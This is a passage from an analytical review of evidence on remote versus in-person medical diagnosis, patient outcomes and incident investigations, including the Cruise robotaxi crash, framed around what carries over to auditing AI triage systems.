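The largest direct comparison of video and in-person diagnosis comes from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group that moved many appointments to video in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine* (Demaerschalk, Pines and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,393 patients who had a video visit for a new problem between March and June 2020 and then saw someone in person for the same problem, in the same department, within 90 days. The patients were at home with no stethoscope,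 otoscope (the instrument for looking into ears) or other attachment. Two medical students independently judged whether the two diagnoses matched, and the lead investigator settled disagreements with a specialist's help.

The diagnoses matched in 86.9% of cases. The rate was 88.4% in specialty care and 81.3% in primary care, a difference that remained after adjustment for other factors. Among specialties, it ranged from 77.3% in ear, nose and throat medicine to 96.0% in psychiatry and psychology. By type of disease, agreement was lowest for ear conditions, at 64.7%, and highest for tumours, at 96.8%. These extremes are imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for ear conditions runs from 42% to 87%, which implies only about 17 patients.

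The reviewers thought 166 of the 313 mismatches could have caused illness or injury and that 36 did, or 1.5% of all patients in the study. They judged that 30 could have led to death and that three did. Demaerschalk and colleagues say some of the primary care patients might have avoided harm by starting with an in-person visit, but they saw no such pattern in specialty care.

The gap between primary and specialty care probably has more to do with patients' earlier tests than with the video. Demaerschalk and colleagues point out that people who come to a Mayo specialist have often been tested extensively elsewhere. Tumours had the highest concordance of all, even though diagnosing one usually takes a tissue sample, which can't be collected over video. Most likely, the biopsy results were already in the file. The video clinician couldn't examine the patient but could read the findings of someone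 who had, much as the physicians in 1975 read the GP's letter. For a system that would be the patient's first contact, the better guide is the primary care figure, which shows that almost one diagnosis in five changed.

Neither longer visits nor previous telemedicine experience was associated with higher concordance. We would expect this if the clinicians lacked information rather than skill, but the evidence is weak because only one clinician in eight had any previous telemedicine experience.

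The selection of patients matters more. About 7,200 eligible patients had a video visit for a new problem, and the study excluded the two-thirds who never came back in person to the same department for it. Demaerschalk and colleagues suspect that these were mostly simple cases, so concordance among all video patients would be higher. That is plausible for people who recovered, but the excluded group might also include patients whose video diagnosis pointed to the wrong specialty and who then went to another department or an emergency room. Concordance among all eligible patients was about 96% if every excluded diagnosis was right, and about 76% if only 70% were. The study doesn't show which figure is closer, and only data on later admissions and emergency visits would help to settle it.

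Using the in-person diagnosis as the reference standard could also bias concordance in either direction. The in-person clinician could read the record, presumably including the notes of the video visit, and may have leaned towards the diagnosis already there, which would inflate concordance. But the same clinician also had the results of any tests done since the video visit, and the illness had typically had another four weeks to develop. Both would lower concordance for reasons unrelated to touch or sight. Imaging helped establish 40% of the in-person diagnoses and laboratory tests 29%, and a video clinician can also order a scan.

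In-person diagnoses aren't perfectly reliable either. Demaerschalk and colleagues cite work by Ohta and colleagues in which concordance was 0.75 for remote first visits and 0.81 for face-to-face ones. If something similar held at Mayo, most of the 13% of diagnoses that changed would have changed even after an in-person first visit. The Mayo study had no comparison group whose first visit was in person, so its results can't separate the effect of video. The 13% is best read as how often a video diagnosis needed revising among patients who came back, not as the loss of accuracy caused by video.

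### Restoring a channel with a device

Some services send the clinician's instruments to the patient. If that brings the diagnoses closer together, the missing channel probably mattered.

Wagner, Lima and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Pediatric Telemedicine Using Remote Physical Examinations*, compared remote and in-person examinations of 690 children who came to two Brazilian hospitals with non-urgent problems. A junior doctor held a device that combines a camera, thermometer, otoscope and digital stethoscope, while a paediatrician in another room watched, listened and gave directions. A different paediatrician then examined the child in person. Agreement was high for most findings, and Wagner and colleagues judged the device reliable for looking at ears, throats and skin and for listening to hearts and lungs.

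The published sensitivity figures, calculated by treating the in-person paediatrician's findings as correct, are less reassuring. The last column of the table, derived from the published figures, shows the agreement a broken device would have achieved by reporting every child as normal.

| Finding | Agreement | Sensitivity | Agreement if every report were "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart murmur | 95% | 41% | 95% |
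| Abnormal abdominal sounds | 92% | 9% | 95% |
| Abnormal lung sounds, such as wheezes | 91% | 37% | 93% |
| Fever | 90% | 51% | 95% |
| Abnormal eardrum | 86% | 64% | 89% |

The broken device matches or outperforms the real one in every row, because most of these children had nothing wrong in the body part being examined. It would still be the worse choice, because it would have missed all 59 abnormal eardrums, while the real device picked up about 38. As in the palpation example, the better option was the less accurate one.

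Low sensitivity doesn't prove that the device was at fault, because doctors also differ in what they hear, especially in the abdomen. Wagner and colleagues didn't compare pairs of in-person examinations, so they couldn't measure how much doctors differ. The device clearly worked poorly on infants, though. Crying and agitation spoiled 250 of its attempts to listen to infants' hearts and lungs, compared with 29 for an ordinary stethoscope, and the sensitivity figures exclude these failed attempts.

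*Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model* (Castillo-Rodenas, Solanas Bacardit and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on 200 children with acute illnesses in rural Catalonia. A nurse sat with the child and used a camera, video otoscope and digital stethoscope under a paediatrician's guidance. The same paediatrician then saw the child in person. The remote consultation could give a safe and correct diagnosis for 129 children (64.5%). The most common obstacle in the other 71 was the need for a hands-on examination, followed by difficulty hearing heart or lung sounds through the link.

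Castillo-Rodenas and colleagues report that the diagnoses agreed in 129 of 165 cases (78.2%). They excluded 35 children for lack of data, but in one table they count those 35 as agreeing, which would raise the figure to 82%. Agreement was 100% among feasible consultations, but only because the definition of feasible included a correct diagnosis, so this figure doesn't show that a paediatrician can tell during the call which diagnoses to trust. The same paediatrician also made both diagnoses within minutes, and so had some reason to stick to the first.

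Feasibility varied widely by type of problem. All seven consultations for eye problems were feasible, as were 20 of 23 for skin problems and 45 of 57 for ear, nose and throat problems. Only 4 of 13 consultations for injuries and 1 of 11 for stomach and bowel problems were feasible.

The accuracy figures in the same study don't show this weakness. They give a sensitivity of 100% for gastrointestinal diagnoses, based on nine children, even though three of the 36 disagreements concerned the gut. A likely reason is that the calculation grouped diagnoses by organ system, so a remote paediatrician who recognised a bowel problem was counted as correct even if the particular diagnosis was wrong. An auditor who saw only the sensitivity would conclude that the abdomen was the safest area to assess by video.

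Castillo-Rodenas and colleagues could classify the type of error in 26 of the 36 disagreements. In 23 of those, the remote assessment had missed a condition, which is the dangerous kind of error. Respiratory illness accounted for 11, including six cases of bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways. Sensitivity for respiratory diagnoses was 68%, even with a stethoscope on the child's chest.

A remote consultation also took longer, at seven minutes compared with four in person, and it occupied two professionals. The paediatricians called the quality of remote consultations poor or very poor in 43% of their responses. The nurses rated them far more favourably, perhaps because they could still see and touch the child.

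### Which diagnoses depend on which channel

The most direct evidence comes from the Mayo study, which recorded how the in-person clinician reached each diagnosis. Remote and in-person diagnoses agreed more often when the clinician's opinion alone was enough than when the diagnosis needed a physical examination, neurological testing or a tissue sample. This suggests that auditors could start by asking how a clinician in the room would confirm each diagnosis the system will make. If the deployment doesn't provide that means of confirmation, and earlier records are unlikely to contain the result, the gap deserves a closer look.

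Psychiatric diagnoses rest mainly on what the patient says, and they change least. Mental health clinicians still feel that they miss things. In *Technology and the clinical encounter*, one complains that the screen doesn't show the patient's whole body. The 96% concordance could mean that seeing these cues would rarely alter a diagnosis, or that the comparison fails to detect the cases where it would, because there is seldom a scan or tissue sample to prove the first clinician wrong.

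Ear, nose and throat diagnoses often depend on seeing inside the body, and a device can give remote clinicians much of that view. Ear conditions had the lowest concordance at Mayo, where patients had no instruments, while most such consultations in Catalonia were feasible with a video otoscope. The two groups of patients were very different, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The remote assessments in Catalonia missed a middle ear infection in three children and wrongly diagnosed one in three others.

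In *Teledermatology*, a survey of 14 systematic reviews, Chow, Smith and colleagues (2024) report that face-to-face dermatology is more accurate than remote care in both diagnosis and treatment, although the two are broadly comparable. Dermatology was also among the fields at Mayo where remote and in-person diagnoses agreed less often, even though skin problems seem well suited to a camera. Part of the reason may be that some skin diagnoses need a tissue sample. A rash is nearly impossible to assess over the telephone because patients struggle to describe it.

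In the studies reviewed here, remote and in-person diagnoses of muscle and joint problems agreed well, even though the field relies on hands-on tests. Vincent, Charron and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Use of Telemedicine by Health Care Providers*, reviewed 23 studies that compared remote and in-person assessment, and pooled seven of them to find a kappa of 0.80 for diagnosis. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. In two studies of treatment plans, the result on a related measure was even higher.

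Several things other than touch could explain this. Clinicians can ask the patient to move a joint and watch it on video. In five of the studies someone was on hand to help with the examination, and in some the assessors also had scans. Many of the patients were already at orthopaedic or physiotherapy clinics, which narrows the range of likely diagnoses. The Catalan children with fresh injuries had only one of these advantages, the nurse, and most of their consultations failed. Vincent and colleagues add that nobody has properly tested whether remote assessment catches red flags, the signs that an ordinary-looking backache has a serious cause. Good agreement on the usual diagnoses is weak evidence that it would catch those rare cases.

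For heart and lung problems, the clinician needs to listen to the chest and often needs tests too. A digital stethoscope can in principle transmit the sounds, but in both studies of children it missed much of what an ordinary stethoscope picked up.

Remote assessment has improved least for the abdomen. None of the devices can press on it, and the Brazilian result of 9% concerns only its sounds. *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* lists acute abdominal problems among those that are hard to assess remotely, along with breathing difficulty and possible cardiac pain. In Catalonia, a trained nurse sat beside the child and could have pressed wherever the paediatrician asked, yet 10 of the 11 consultations for stomach and bowel problems still failed. Presumably a description of how an abdomen feels is a poor substitute for feeling it. A telephone service that plans to have someone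 on site report what they feel should therefore test how good those reports are before relying on them.

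## Patient outcomes after remote and in-person care

If remote clinicians miss things that an examination would reveal, more of their patients should later go to emergency departments, be admitted to hospital or die. Many studies have compared these outcomes after remote and in-person care, and most have found small differences or none. This is some evidence that losing a channel of information rarely harms patients. It is weaker evidence for services that can't examine patients in person, because most of the services studied could bring a patient in when the call wasn't enough.

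### Randomised trials

Scott, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of telehealth care on escalation to emergency care*, pooled trials that randomly assigned people to remote or in-person care. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. In three trials with 11,539 people, the risk ratio for emergency department visits (the risk with remote care divided by the risk with in-person care) was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.29). For hospital admission it was 1.17 within one month (0.89 to 1.54), 1.14 within three months (0.87 to 1.50) and 0.89 within a year (0.56 to 1.41). For deaths it was 0.99 (0.61 to 1.61). Scott and colleagues conclude that remote care does not increase escalation to emergency care, but the intervals support only the weaker claim that the trials did not detect an increase.

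Eight of the ten trials provide little evidence about diagnosis, because they followed people with known conditions, such as asthma or recent surgery. Seven of those eight began with in-person care. The two groups in a trial can also receive different amounts of care. In a trial of rehabilitation for chronic lung disease, the remote group had far fewer emergency visits, but its programme had 144 sessions in a year, compared with 96 for the in-person group.

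The other two trials enrolled patients who had telephoned for a same-day appointment. One of them, ESTEEM, supplied more than nine in ten of the people in the emergency department analysis. *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) describes the trial, which ran at 42 British practices. Some practices carried on as usual. In others, a GP, or a nurse using decision-support software, phoned the patient back first. Receptionists excluded people seeking emergency care and those who had difficulty communicating by telephone. The clinician could book the patient in for the same day, and practices reserved appointments for this.

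ESTEEM compared ordinary appointments with a telephone call followed by an appointment whenever the clinician or patient wanted one. Few patients therefore had only a call. Of those phoned by a GP, 21% had no further primary care contact in the next 28 days and no hospital admission in the first week, compared with 8% of those phoned by a nurse. The trial is useful to a practice manager, but it doesn't measure the effect of losing the physical examination.

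In the smaller trial, by McKinstry and colleagues, the doctor could also see telephone patients later that day. According to *Telephone consultations for general practice*, a systematic review, the telephone patients had on average 0.2 more follow-up consultations and were less likely to have their blood pressure measured. Harm from undetected high blood pressure usually takes years to develop, so short trials are unlikely to show it.

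Scott and colleagues also compared video with telephone, which comes closer to testing the effect of a single channel of information. The risk ratio for emergency visits was 0.67 in favour of video, but the interval ran from 0.41 to 1.12. When they assumed in a second analysis that video has the same effect in every trial, the interval narrowed to between 0.52 and 0.93. They advise caution because there were only three trials and they had not planned the second analysis. The direction of the effect is at least what one would expect if seeing the patient helps.

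*Telemedicine and Access to Elective Cholecystectomy for Socially Vulnerable Adults*, a trial of 60 people, does not clearly show that remote consultations lead to more emergency gallbladder surgery. It randomly assigned 30 people to a remote consultation and 30 to an in-person one. Three people in the remote group had emergency operations, compared with none in the in-person group, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The difference is statistically significant when only people who had surgery are counted (3 of 7 against 0 of 14), but random assignment does not make those smaller groups comparable. Six remote patients also missed their consultation, compared with one in-person patient, so missed appointments may explain the emergencies better than the lack of an in-person examination does.

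### How much harm the trials could miss

In ESTEEM's usual-care practices, about 30 in every 1,000 patients went to an emergency department within 28 days. At that rate, the pooled interval ranges from three fewer patients per 1,000 with remote care to nine more. The trials therefore don't rule out that a service taking a million calls a year could cause almost 9,000 extra patients to go to an emergency department. About nine in 1,000 usual-care patients had an emergency admission within a week, and at that rate the one-month interval for admissions extends to five more per 1,000.

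The pooled trials are especially likely to miss rare harms. Suppose 5 callers in 1,000 have a problem that only an examination would reveal, and that missing it always leads to an emergency visit they would otherwise have avoided. If the service never examines anyone, emergency visits rise from 30 to 35 per 1,000, a risk ratio of 1.17. If clinicians bring in four of the five for an examination, visits rise to 31, a ratio of 1.03. Both ratios are well inside the interval, so the pooled trials can't distinguish a service that examines most of these callers from one that examines none.

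A trial would need about 20,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect, and more if patients at the same practice tend to have similar outcomes. ESTEEM had just over 5,000 in each group, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that it was too small to rule out differences in safety. Eight patients died within a week of their call: five in the GP-call group, two in the nurse-call group and one in the usual-care group. Independent reviewers judged that none of the deaths was related to the trial.

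Some harms would not appear in these counts however large the sample. A patient with appendicitis will probably go to hospital whether a doctor recognises it today or in two days, so the count is one admission either way, even if the appendix bursts during the delay. An emergency visit may also be a success if the remote clinician spotted the danger and sent the patient there.

The records may also omit the care settings where harm would appear. *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections* (2026) found fewer bacterial diagnoses after remote visits, but no significant difference in follow-up visits or antibiotics over the next 14 days. This is some evidence that doctors weren't missing infections that needed treatment. But the data covered only primary care, and a parent whose child suddenly got worse might well have gone to an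 emergency department instead.

### Two large studies of children

Cohort studies follow patients through ordinary care and are large enough to detect small differences. *Health Care Utilization With Telemedicine and In-Person Visits in Pediatric Primary Care* (Casey, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers 782,596 appointments in 2022 at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system where families could choose a telephone, video or in-person visit. The table gives the adjusted results for the seven days after each appointment.

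| First visit | Emergency department visit | Admission to hospital | In-person follow-up with a paediatrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 1.75% | 0.14% | 4.3% |
| Video | 2.04% | 0.12% | 14.4% |

Per 1,000 appointments, video visits led to about 3 more emergency visits and about 100 more in-person follow-ups than in-person visits did. Almost half of the follow-ups after video took place within a day, compared with 8% of those after an in-person visit. Casey and colleagues think paediatricians probably asked for many of these prompt visits because they needed an examination or a test, though the records don't show whether the doctor or the parent asked. *Treatment and Follow-up Care Associated With Patient-Scheduled Primary Care Telemedicine* (Reed, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Kaiser study of 1.1 million patients, also found slightly more office follow-up after remote visits,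 but no significant difference in emergency visits or admissions.

The effect was larger in Ontario. *Virtual Care Provision and Emergency Department Use Among Children and Youth* (Freire, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers one episode of illness in each of 2.6 million children and counts emergency visits in the three days after the appointment. At ages 3 months to under 2 years, 4.4% of children had an emergency visit after a virtual appointment and 3.5% after an in-person one. After adjustment, the risk was 1.49 times as high with virtual care (confidence interval 1.41 to 1.57), or roughly 17 extra visits per 1,000 children. For babies under 3 months the ratio was 1.12, with a confidence interval that included 1 (no difference). Doctors may send sick babies that young for urgent tests whether they first see them virtually or in person.

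Freire and colleagues describe the later emergency visits as generally low-acuity, meaning hospital staff gave them a low priority on arrival. For low-acuity visits at ages 3 months to under 2 years, the adjusted ratio was 1.86. They suggest that parents may want the reassurance of a physical examination. But their raw counts for this age group show that almost all the excess was in the middle priority category, "urgent", which accounted for 2.5% of children after virtual visits and 1.6% after in-person ones. The adjusted analyses covered only the categories above and below it. Reassurance is probably part of the explanation, but given these counts, some of the children may have needed to be seen.

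### Who gets a remote visit

Neither of these studies assigned children to remote or in-person visits at random. If the children who have remote visits differ from the others in ways that affect their later care, the comparison mixes the effect of the visit type with the effect of those differences, a problem called confounding.

Among patients aged 2 to 17 in Ontario, emergency visits were less common after virtual appointments (2.2%) than after in-person ones (2.4%), but the adjusted risk was 19% higher after virtual appointments. Confounding appears to have reversed the raw result. One likely reason is that children seen virtually were better connected to a doctor. Of these children, 69% had seen the same practitioner in the previous two years, compared with 53% of those seen in person. The invented figures below show how such a difference can reverse a comparison.

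| | In-person visits | Later emergency visits | Virtual visits | Later emergency visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child has a regular doctor | 5,000 | 50 (1.0%) | 8,000 | 96 (1.2%) |
| Child has no regular doctor | 5,000 | 200 (4.0%) | 2,000 | 96 (4.8%) |
| All children | 10,000 | 250 (2.5%) | 10,000 | 192 (1.9%) |

In each row, a virtual visit raises the risk by a fifth. The total shows the opposite because most virtual visits involve children who seldom go to an emergency department. Adjustment corrects this by comparing similar children, but it can only account for recorded factors. Neither study had a measure of how ill the child was at the first appointment.

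That omission probably explains another of Freire and colleagues' results. After adjustment, children aged 3 months to under 2 years were 41% less likely to be admitted or die after a virtual visit than after an in-person one. It is more plausible that parents and receptionists sent the sickest children to be seen in person than that video calls protected toddlers from serious illness. Doctors who examined a very sick child may also have arranged an admission immediately. If differences in how sick the children were still distort the admission figures after adjustment, they may distort the emergency figures too, and the true excess could be larger than 49%. But unrecorded differences between families could have inflated that figure.

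The same problem is much bigger in *Specialty-specific Evaluation of Virtual care Outcomes* (Mondoux, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025), which matched 9.3 million virtual visits in Ontario with as many in-person ones on age, sex, region, previous health care and other factors. Among patients of family doctors, 2,862 died within a week of a virtual visit and 6,198 within a week of an in-person one. Mondoux and colleagues attribute the worse in-person outcomes mainly to sicker patients being seen in person. They add, correctly, that there is no evidence in the data that virtual care is less safe in the short term. But the data could hardly have shown this, because any harm from virtual care would have had to outweigh a twofold difference in deaths.

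Much of the remaining literature has similar weaknesses. Hatef, Wilson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 77 studies in *Effectiveness of telehealth versus in-person care during the COVID-19 pandemic* and found mostly small differences, but judged 61% of the studies to have a serious or high risk of bias. Only a third adjusted for patients' characteristics, and 43% compared remote care during the pandemic with in-person care before it. The direction of the results also varies. *Episode Charges and Subsequent Visits After Telemedicine vs In-Person Care* (2026) reports fewer later visits after remote appointments (3.44 per patient, versus 4.44), whereas the Kaiser studies found more in-person follow-up.

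### Admissions that were planned

A later admission also isn't necessarily a sign that someone missed something. Among anaesthetists' patients in Mondoux and colleagues' study, 15.3% went into hospital within a week of a virtual visit, compared with 10.2% after an in-person one. In the same week, 13.8% of the virtual group had an operation, compared with 9.3% of the in-person group. Anaesthetists assess people before surgery, and patients due for an operation within days were apparently more likely to have that assessment remotely. An auditor who looked only at admissions might attribute the difference to harm from missing examinations.

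The counts fit this explanation. The virtual group had 1,265 more admissions and 1,133 more patients who had operations, so surgery could account for about 90% of the excess admissions. Missed diagnoses would be more likely to appear in emergency department visits, which were almost equal in the two groups, at 490 and 496.

In obstetrics and gynaecology, by contrast, admission rates were lower after virtual visits (0.7%) than after in-person ones (2.0%). Births probably explain this, since clinics have good reason to see women in person as delivery approaches. In both specialties, the admission rate mostly reflects why the patient had an appointment. Only unplanned admissions for a related problem would be useful evidence of a missed diagnosis.

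### Averages that conceal a gap

*Impact of Initial Cardiology Telemedicine Evaluation on Follow-Up Visits for Common Conditions* (Kalwani, Koos and colleagues, 2025) used differences between clinicians to reduce the confounding. At Stanford's cardiology clinics, a coordinator offered each new patient the next available appointment. The share of new patients seen remotely ranged from none to all across the 40 clinicians, so the type of visit depended partly on who was free. The study used this share as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the type of visit but should not otherwise affect the outcome. In effect, it compared patients by how often their clinician saw new patients remotely instead of by the type of visit they had.

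Across 5,528 patients, a remote first visit led to 5.5 more follow-up visits per 100 patients over six months, and the interval included zero. The average combined opposite effects:

| Reason for the first visit | Change in follow-up visits per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Breathlessness | +37.0 |
| Chest pain | +36.9 |
| Palpitations | +34.9 |
| Fainting or dizziness | +29.8 |
| Abnormal cholesterol or other blood fats | −24.5 |
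| Coronary artery disease | −29.5 |

The increases are all for symptoms that a clinician has yet to explain, which often call for an examination or a heart tracing, while the decreases are for known conditions that doctors manage mainly with drugs and advice. One would expect this pattern if the missing channel mattered for only some decisions. The evidence is indirect, because Kalwani and colleagues counted visits rather than measuring patients' health, and some people may have booked extra visits because remote ones are convenient. The results could also be biased if clinicians who favoured remote visits got sicker patients. The researchers' checks suggested that this was not the case, but they had no direct measure of severity.

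In most services, people also sort patients before the visit. Kaiser families used telephone and video for most mental health visits and least often for muscle and joint problems. *Uses of Virtual Care in Primary Care* (Agarwal, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) treats this sorting as one of the basic functions of primary care. A service that sorts well can have good results because it doesn't use remote visits for cases where an examination would matter.

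In some groups of patients, average outcomes differ between remote and in-person care. *Excess Cost of Telehealth Use in Radiation Oncology* covers Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, during courses of radiotherapy. Of those who had some remote visits with their doctor, 38.2% used an emergency department, compared with 30.2% of those who had only in-person visits. Hospital stays were also more common, at 29.9% compared with 21.6%, and the difference remained after adjustment for other clinical factors. Remote visits were unusual in this group, so the patients who had them may have differed in ways the data did not capture. But radiotherapy often has side effects that a doctor can see or feel, and if remote visits miss them, enough patients may be harmed to change the average.

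### What carries over to an AI system

None of these studies tested an AI system that decides what happens to patients, so applying their results to one is an inference. The outcomes came from whole systems of care in which people screened callers, clinicians could arrange to see patients in person, and families could go to an emergency department if they were still worried.

The ESTEEM trial would be relevant to an AI system that replaced the GP who makes the call, with nothing else changed. The system could book people to be examined, so its results would depend on whether it brought in the right ones. A language model may decide cases that it should defer, as the eligibility tests showed. A more cautious system could fail by bringing in so many people that it fills the reserved appointments.

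An AI system would need to do more than match the clinicians' rate of escalation. At Kaiser, roughly 7% of video visits led to an in-person visit within a day. A system that brought in a random 7% of patients would match that rate but leave about 93% of the problems that video didn't reveal unexamined.

These trials provide almost no evidence that the system is safe if it can close a case and has no appointment to offer. The closest comparison in ESTEEM is the 21% of patients called by a GP who needed no further contact, but they were in that group because clinicians and patients decided that a call was enough. Their good outcomes don't show what would have happened if the other 79% had been refused an appointment.

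Patients could still seek help elsewhere, as many of the Ontario parents did. That option protects only those who suspect that something is wrong, and a confident answer from the system might persuade some of them to stay at home. Kaiser's results describe families who chose a remote visit when they could have had an in-person one. If an AI system becomes the only way into a service, it will also receive the patients who would have chosen to be examined, for whom an examination is most likely to matter.

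## Incident investigations in remote care and automated driving

An investigator's file on a single case often shows how the patient came to harm, which average outcomes don't. It may record what the patient said, what the clinician concluded and what a later examination or post-mortem found. We can use these details to judge whether a missing channel of information mattered and who could have caught the error.

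Incident files can't show how often missing information leads to a bad decision, because they contain only reported cases and leave out the calls that went well. They also make it easy to mistake a gap that was merely present for a cause. Clinicians can't touch a patient by telephone, so touch is missing from every telephone call, including those that end well. Before counting a gap as a cause, an investigator has to show that the missing fact would probably have changed the decision.

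### Ninety-five incidents in British remote care

*Patient safety in remote primary care encounters*, a UK study, draws on 95 safety incidents: 69 complaints, 16 settled compensation claims, six cases from a Welsh telephone advice service and four from a national investigation of telephone advice during the COVID-19 pandemic. It traces the incidents to an unsuitable mode of contact, poor rapport, inadequate information gathering, limited clinical assessment, the wrong care pathway and too little attention to the patient's social circumstances. Only some of these are gaps in what a remote clinician can observe, since a clinician can also fail to build rapport or ask the wrong questions in person.

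The published examples show that information can go missing in different ways. The researchers changed ages and clinical details to disguise the cases, so the examples show the types of failure but not the exact facts.

In one case, an out-of-hours telephone service told an elderly woman that she was constipated, and her GP then prescribed laxatives without seeing her. She went to hospital the next day with a bowel obstruction caused by a trapped hernia, and died in the operating theatre. This is the closest real counterpart to the palpation example, since a trapped hernia usually forms a lump that a doctor can feel. Nobody could have felt it over the telephone, but the GP could have asked her to come in for an examination.

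Another woman, 28 weeks pregnant, rang the telephone service about leaking urine. The call handler followed a set of questions for urinary problems, and neither the handler nor the clinician who took over realised that her waters had broken. She was in active labour when she reached hospital, too late for the steroids that would have helped her premature baby. The telephone was probably adequate in this case, but the script led away from the questions that might have revealed the problem. Any automated system that chooses its questions based on the first symptom reported runs the same risk.

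It can be hard to tell whether information was missing or was available but not used. A 40-year-old woman who had had a caesarean six weeks earlier told her GP in a call that she had a dry cough, a fast heart rate and shortness of breath. The GP advised her to take a COVID test and to call again if certain other symptoms developed. She died the next day from a blood clot in the lungs. Her practice later concluded that staff would have measured her blood oxygen at a face-to-face visit, and that the reading might have led them to suspect the clot. That is plausible, but recent surgery, breathlessness and a fast pulse are also warning signs of a clot, and the GP knew about all three. The practice also reached its conclusion knowing how she had died, which makes the missing measurement look more decisive than it may have seemed during the call.

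Supplying the missing instrument doesn't always help. A 73-year-old woman with diabetes became increasingly breathless after being diagnosed with a viral illness, and was given a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen. Four days later she was found dead at home, having died of a heart attack and heart failure.

In some cases the important fact never reached a clinician. A woman in her 70s rang her practice with sudden breathlessness. The receptionist promised an emergency call from the doctor, was distracted by a patient in the waiting room and never put the woman on the list. The woman died that afternoon. In another complaint, an elderly man couldn't use his practice's online form, and when he telephoned instead, the practice sent him back to the form and told him to get a relative to complete it. A test of how well doctors handle the requests they receive would have missed both failures.

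Almost all of the 95 incidents involved the telephone, but without a count of the telephone and video consultations they came from, we can't conclude that video is safer. Patients with heart or abdominal emergencies, vague symptoms, difficulty communicating or a condition that had not responded to treatment seemed especially vulnerable.

### Why harm was rare

The researchers also followed 12 general practices in England, Scotland and Wales from 2021 to 2023, using interviews and visits to find out why things usually went right. Their early fieldwork found much worry about remote care among staff and patients but no actual case of harm.

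This is consistent with a low rate of harm, but 12 practices are too few to measure that rate. Suppose each practice held 10,000 remote consultations a year and one consultation in 200,000 led to serious harm. The 12 practices would see on average about one such case in two years, with a 30% chance of seeing none. At the same rate, a country with 100 million remote consultations a year would have 500 cases. This is why the researchers had to get their incidents from national bodies.

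The practices were understaffed and very busy, and patients passed through complicated arrangements involving several people. The researchers concluded that safety often depended on individuals who took the initiative, spoke up or adapted the arrangements to a particular patient. Reception staff, for example, decided how a patient would be seen and sometimes broke the rules to protect someone.

An AI system that took over the receptionist's job could follow the written procedure perfectly and still remove this safeguard. The practice's past safety record would then be a poor guide to its future safety, since part of that record came from work that isn't in the procedure. The fieldwork can't show how much harm the staff prevented, because the researchers had no comparable practices where staff simply followed the rules. But it suggests that an auditor should watch people do the job before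 listing the channels they use.

### The Cruise crash

Incident files on automated driving are often more precise than medical ones because the car records its own inputs. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road.

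Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash sequence from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned, which included a partly redacted technical analysis. Times are in seconds from the Cruise car's impact with the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead. The Cruise car, at about 5.5 mph, keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph |
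| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software stops tracking her, and from then on recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead |
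| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, which slows it |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

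The Cruise car's first impact with the pedestrian is better explained by a lack of skill than by missing information. She was in clear view before the Nissan hit her, and the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one. According to the technical analysis, the Cruise car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

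The dragging is harder to classify. One of the car's main sensors was lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. When the pedestrian was very close, the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, so the software estimated her position poorly just before the impact. It then used that estimate to determine the type of collision. Pulling over after a side impact is reasonable because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is dangerous when a person is underneath. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.

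### How much of it was a structural gap?

On its own, the lidar's blind area is a structural gap, because no software improvement will make the laser pass through the car. But the relevant fact was that a person was under the car, and the system had other evidence of that. The left wide-angle camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the event. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. It also had a record of a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle a few feet away and had then disappeared.

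A better model with the same inputs could probably have recognised the danger, so the system failed mainly because it didn't use information it had. This judgement could be challenged as hindsight, since the investigators knew there were legs to look for in the video. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. They may be right about tracking, but the car could have stayed still without locating her if its software had treated losing track of her as a reason not to move.

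A human driver can't see under the car either. According to the technical analysis, though, an attentive driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver can get out and look, which the Cruise car couldn't do, though people in Arizona could look on its behalf.

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent the remote staff a short video of the collision, and one account of what they observed reads "You could see and hear the bumps". But the car was already pulling over when they connected. It had waited only about a twentieth of a second after stopping, so nothing they knew could have affected its decision to start moving. This was a structural gap in the deployment, because the car should have had the staff's information before making that decision.

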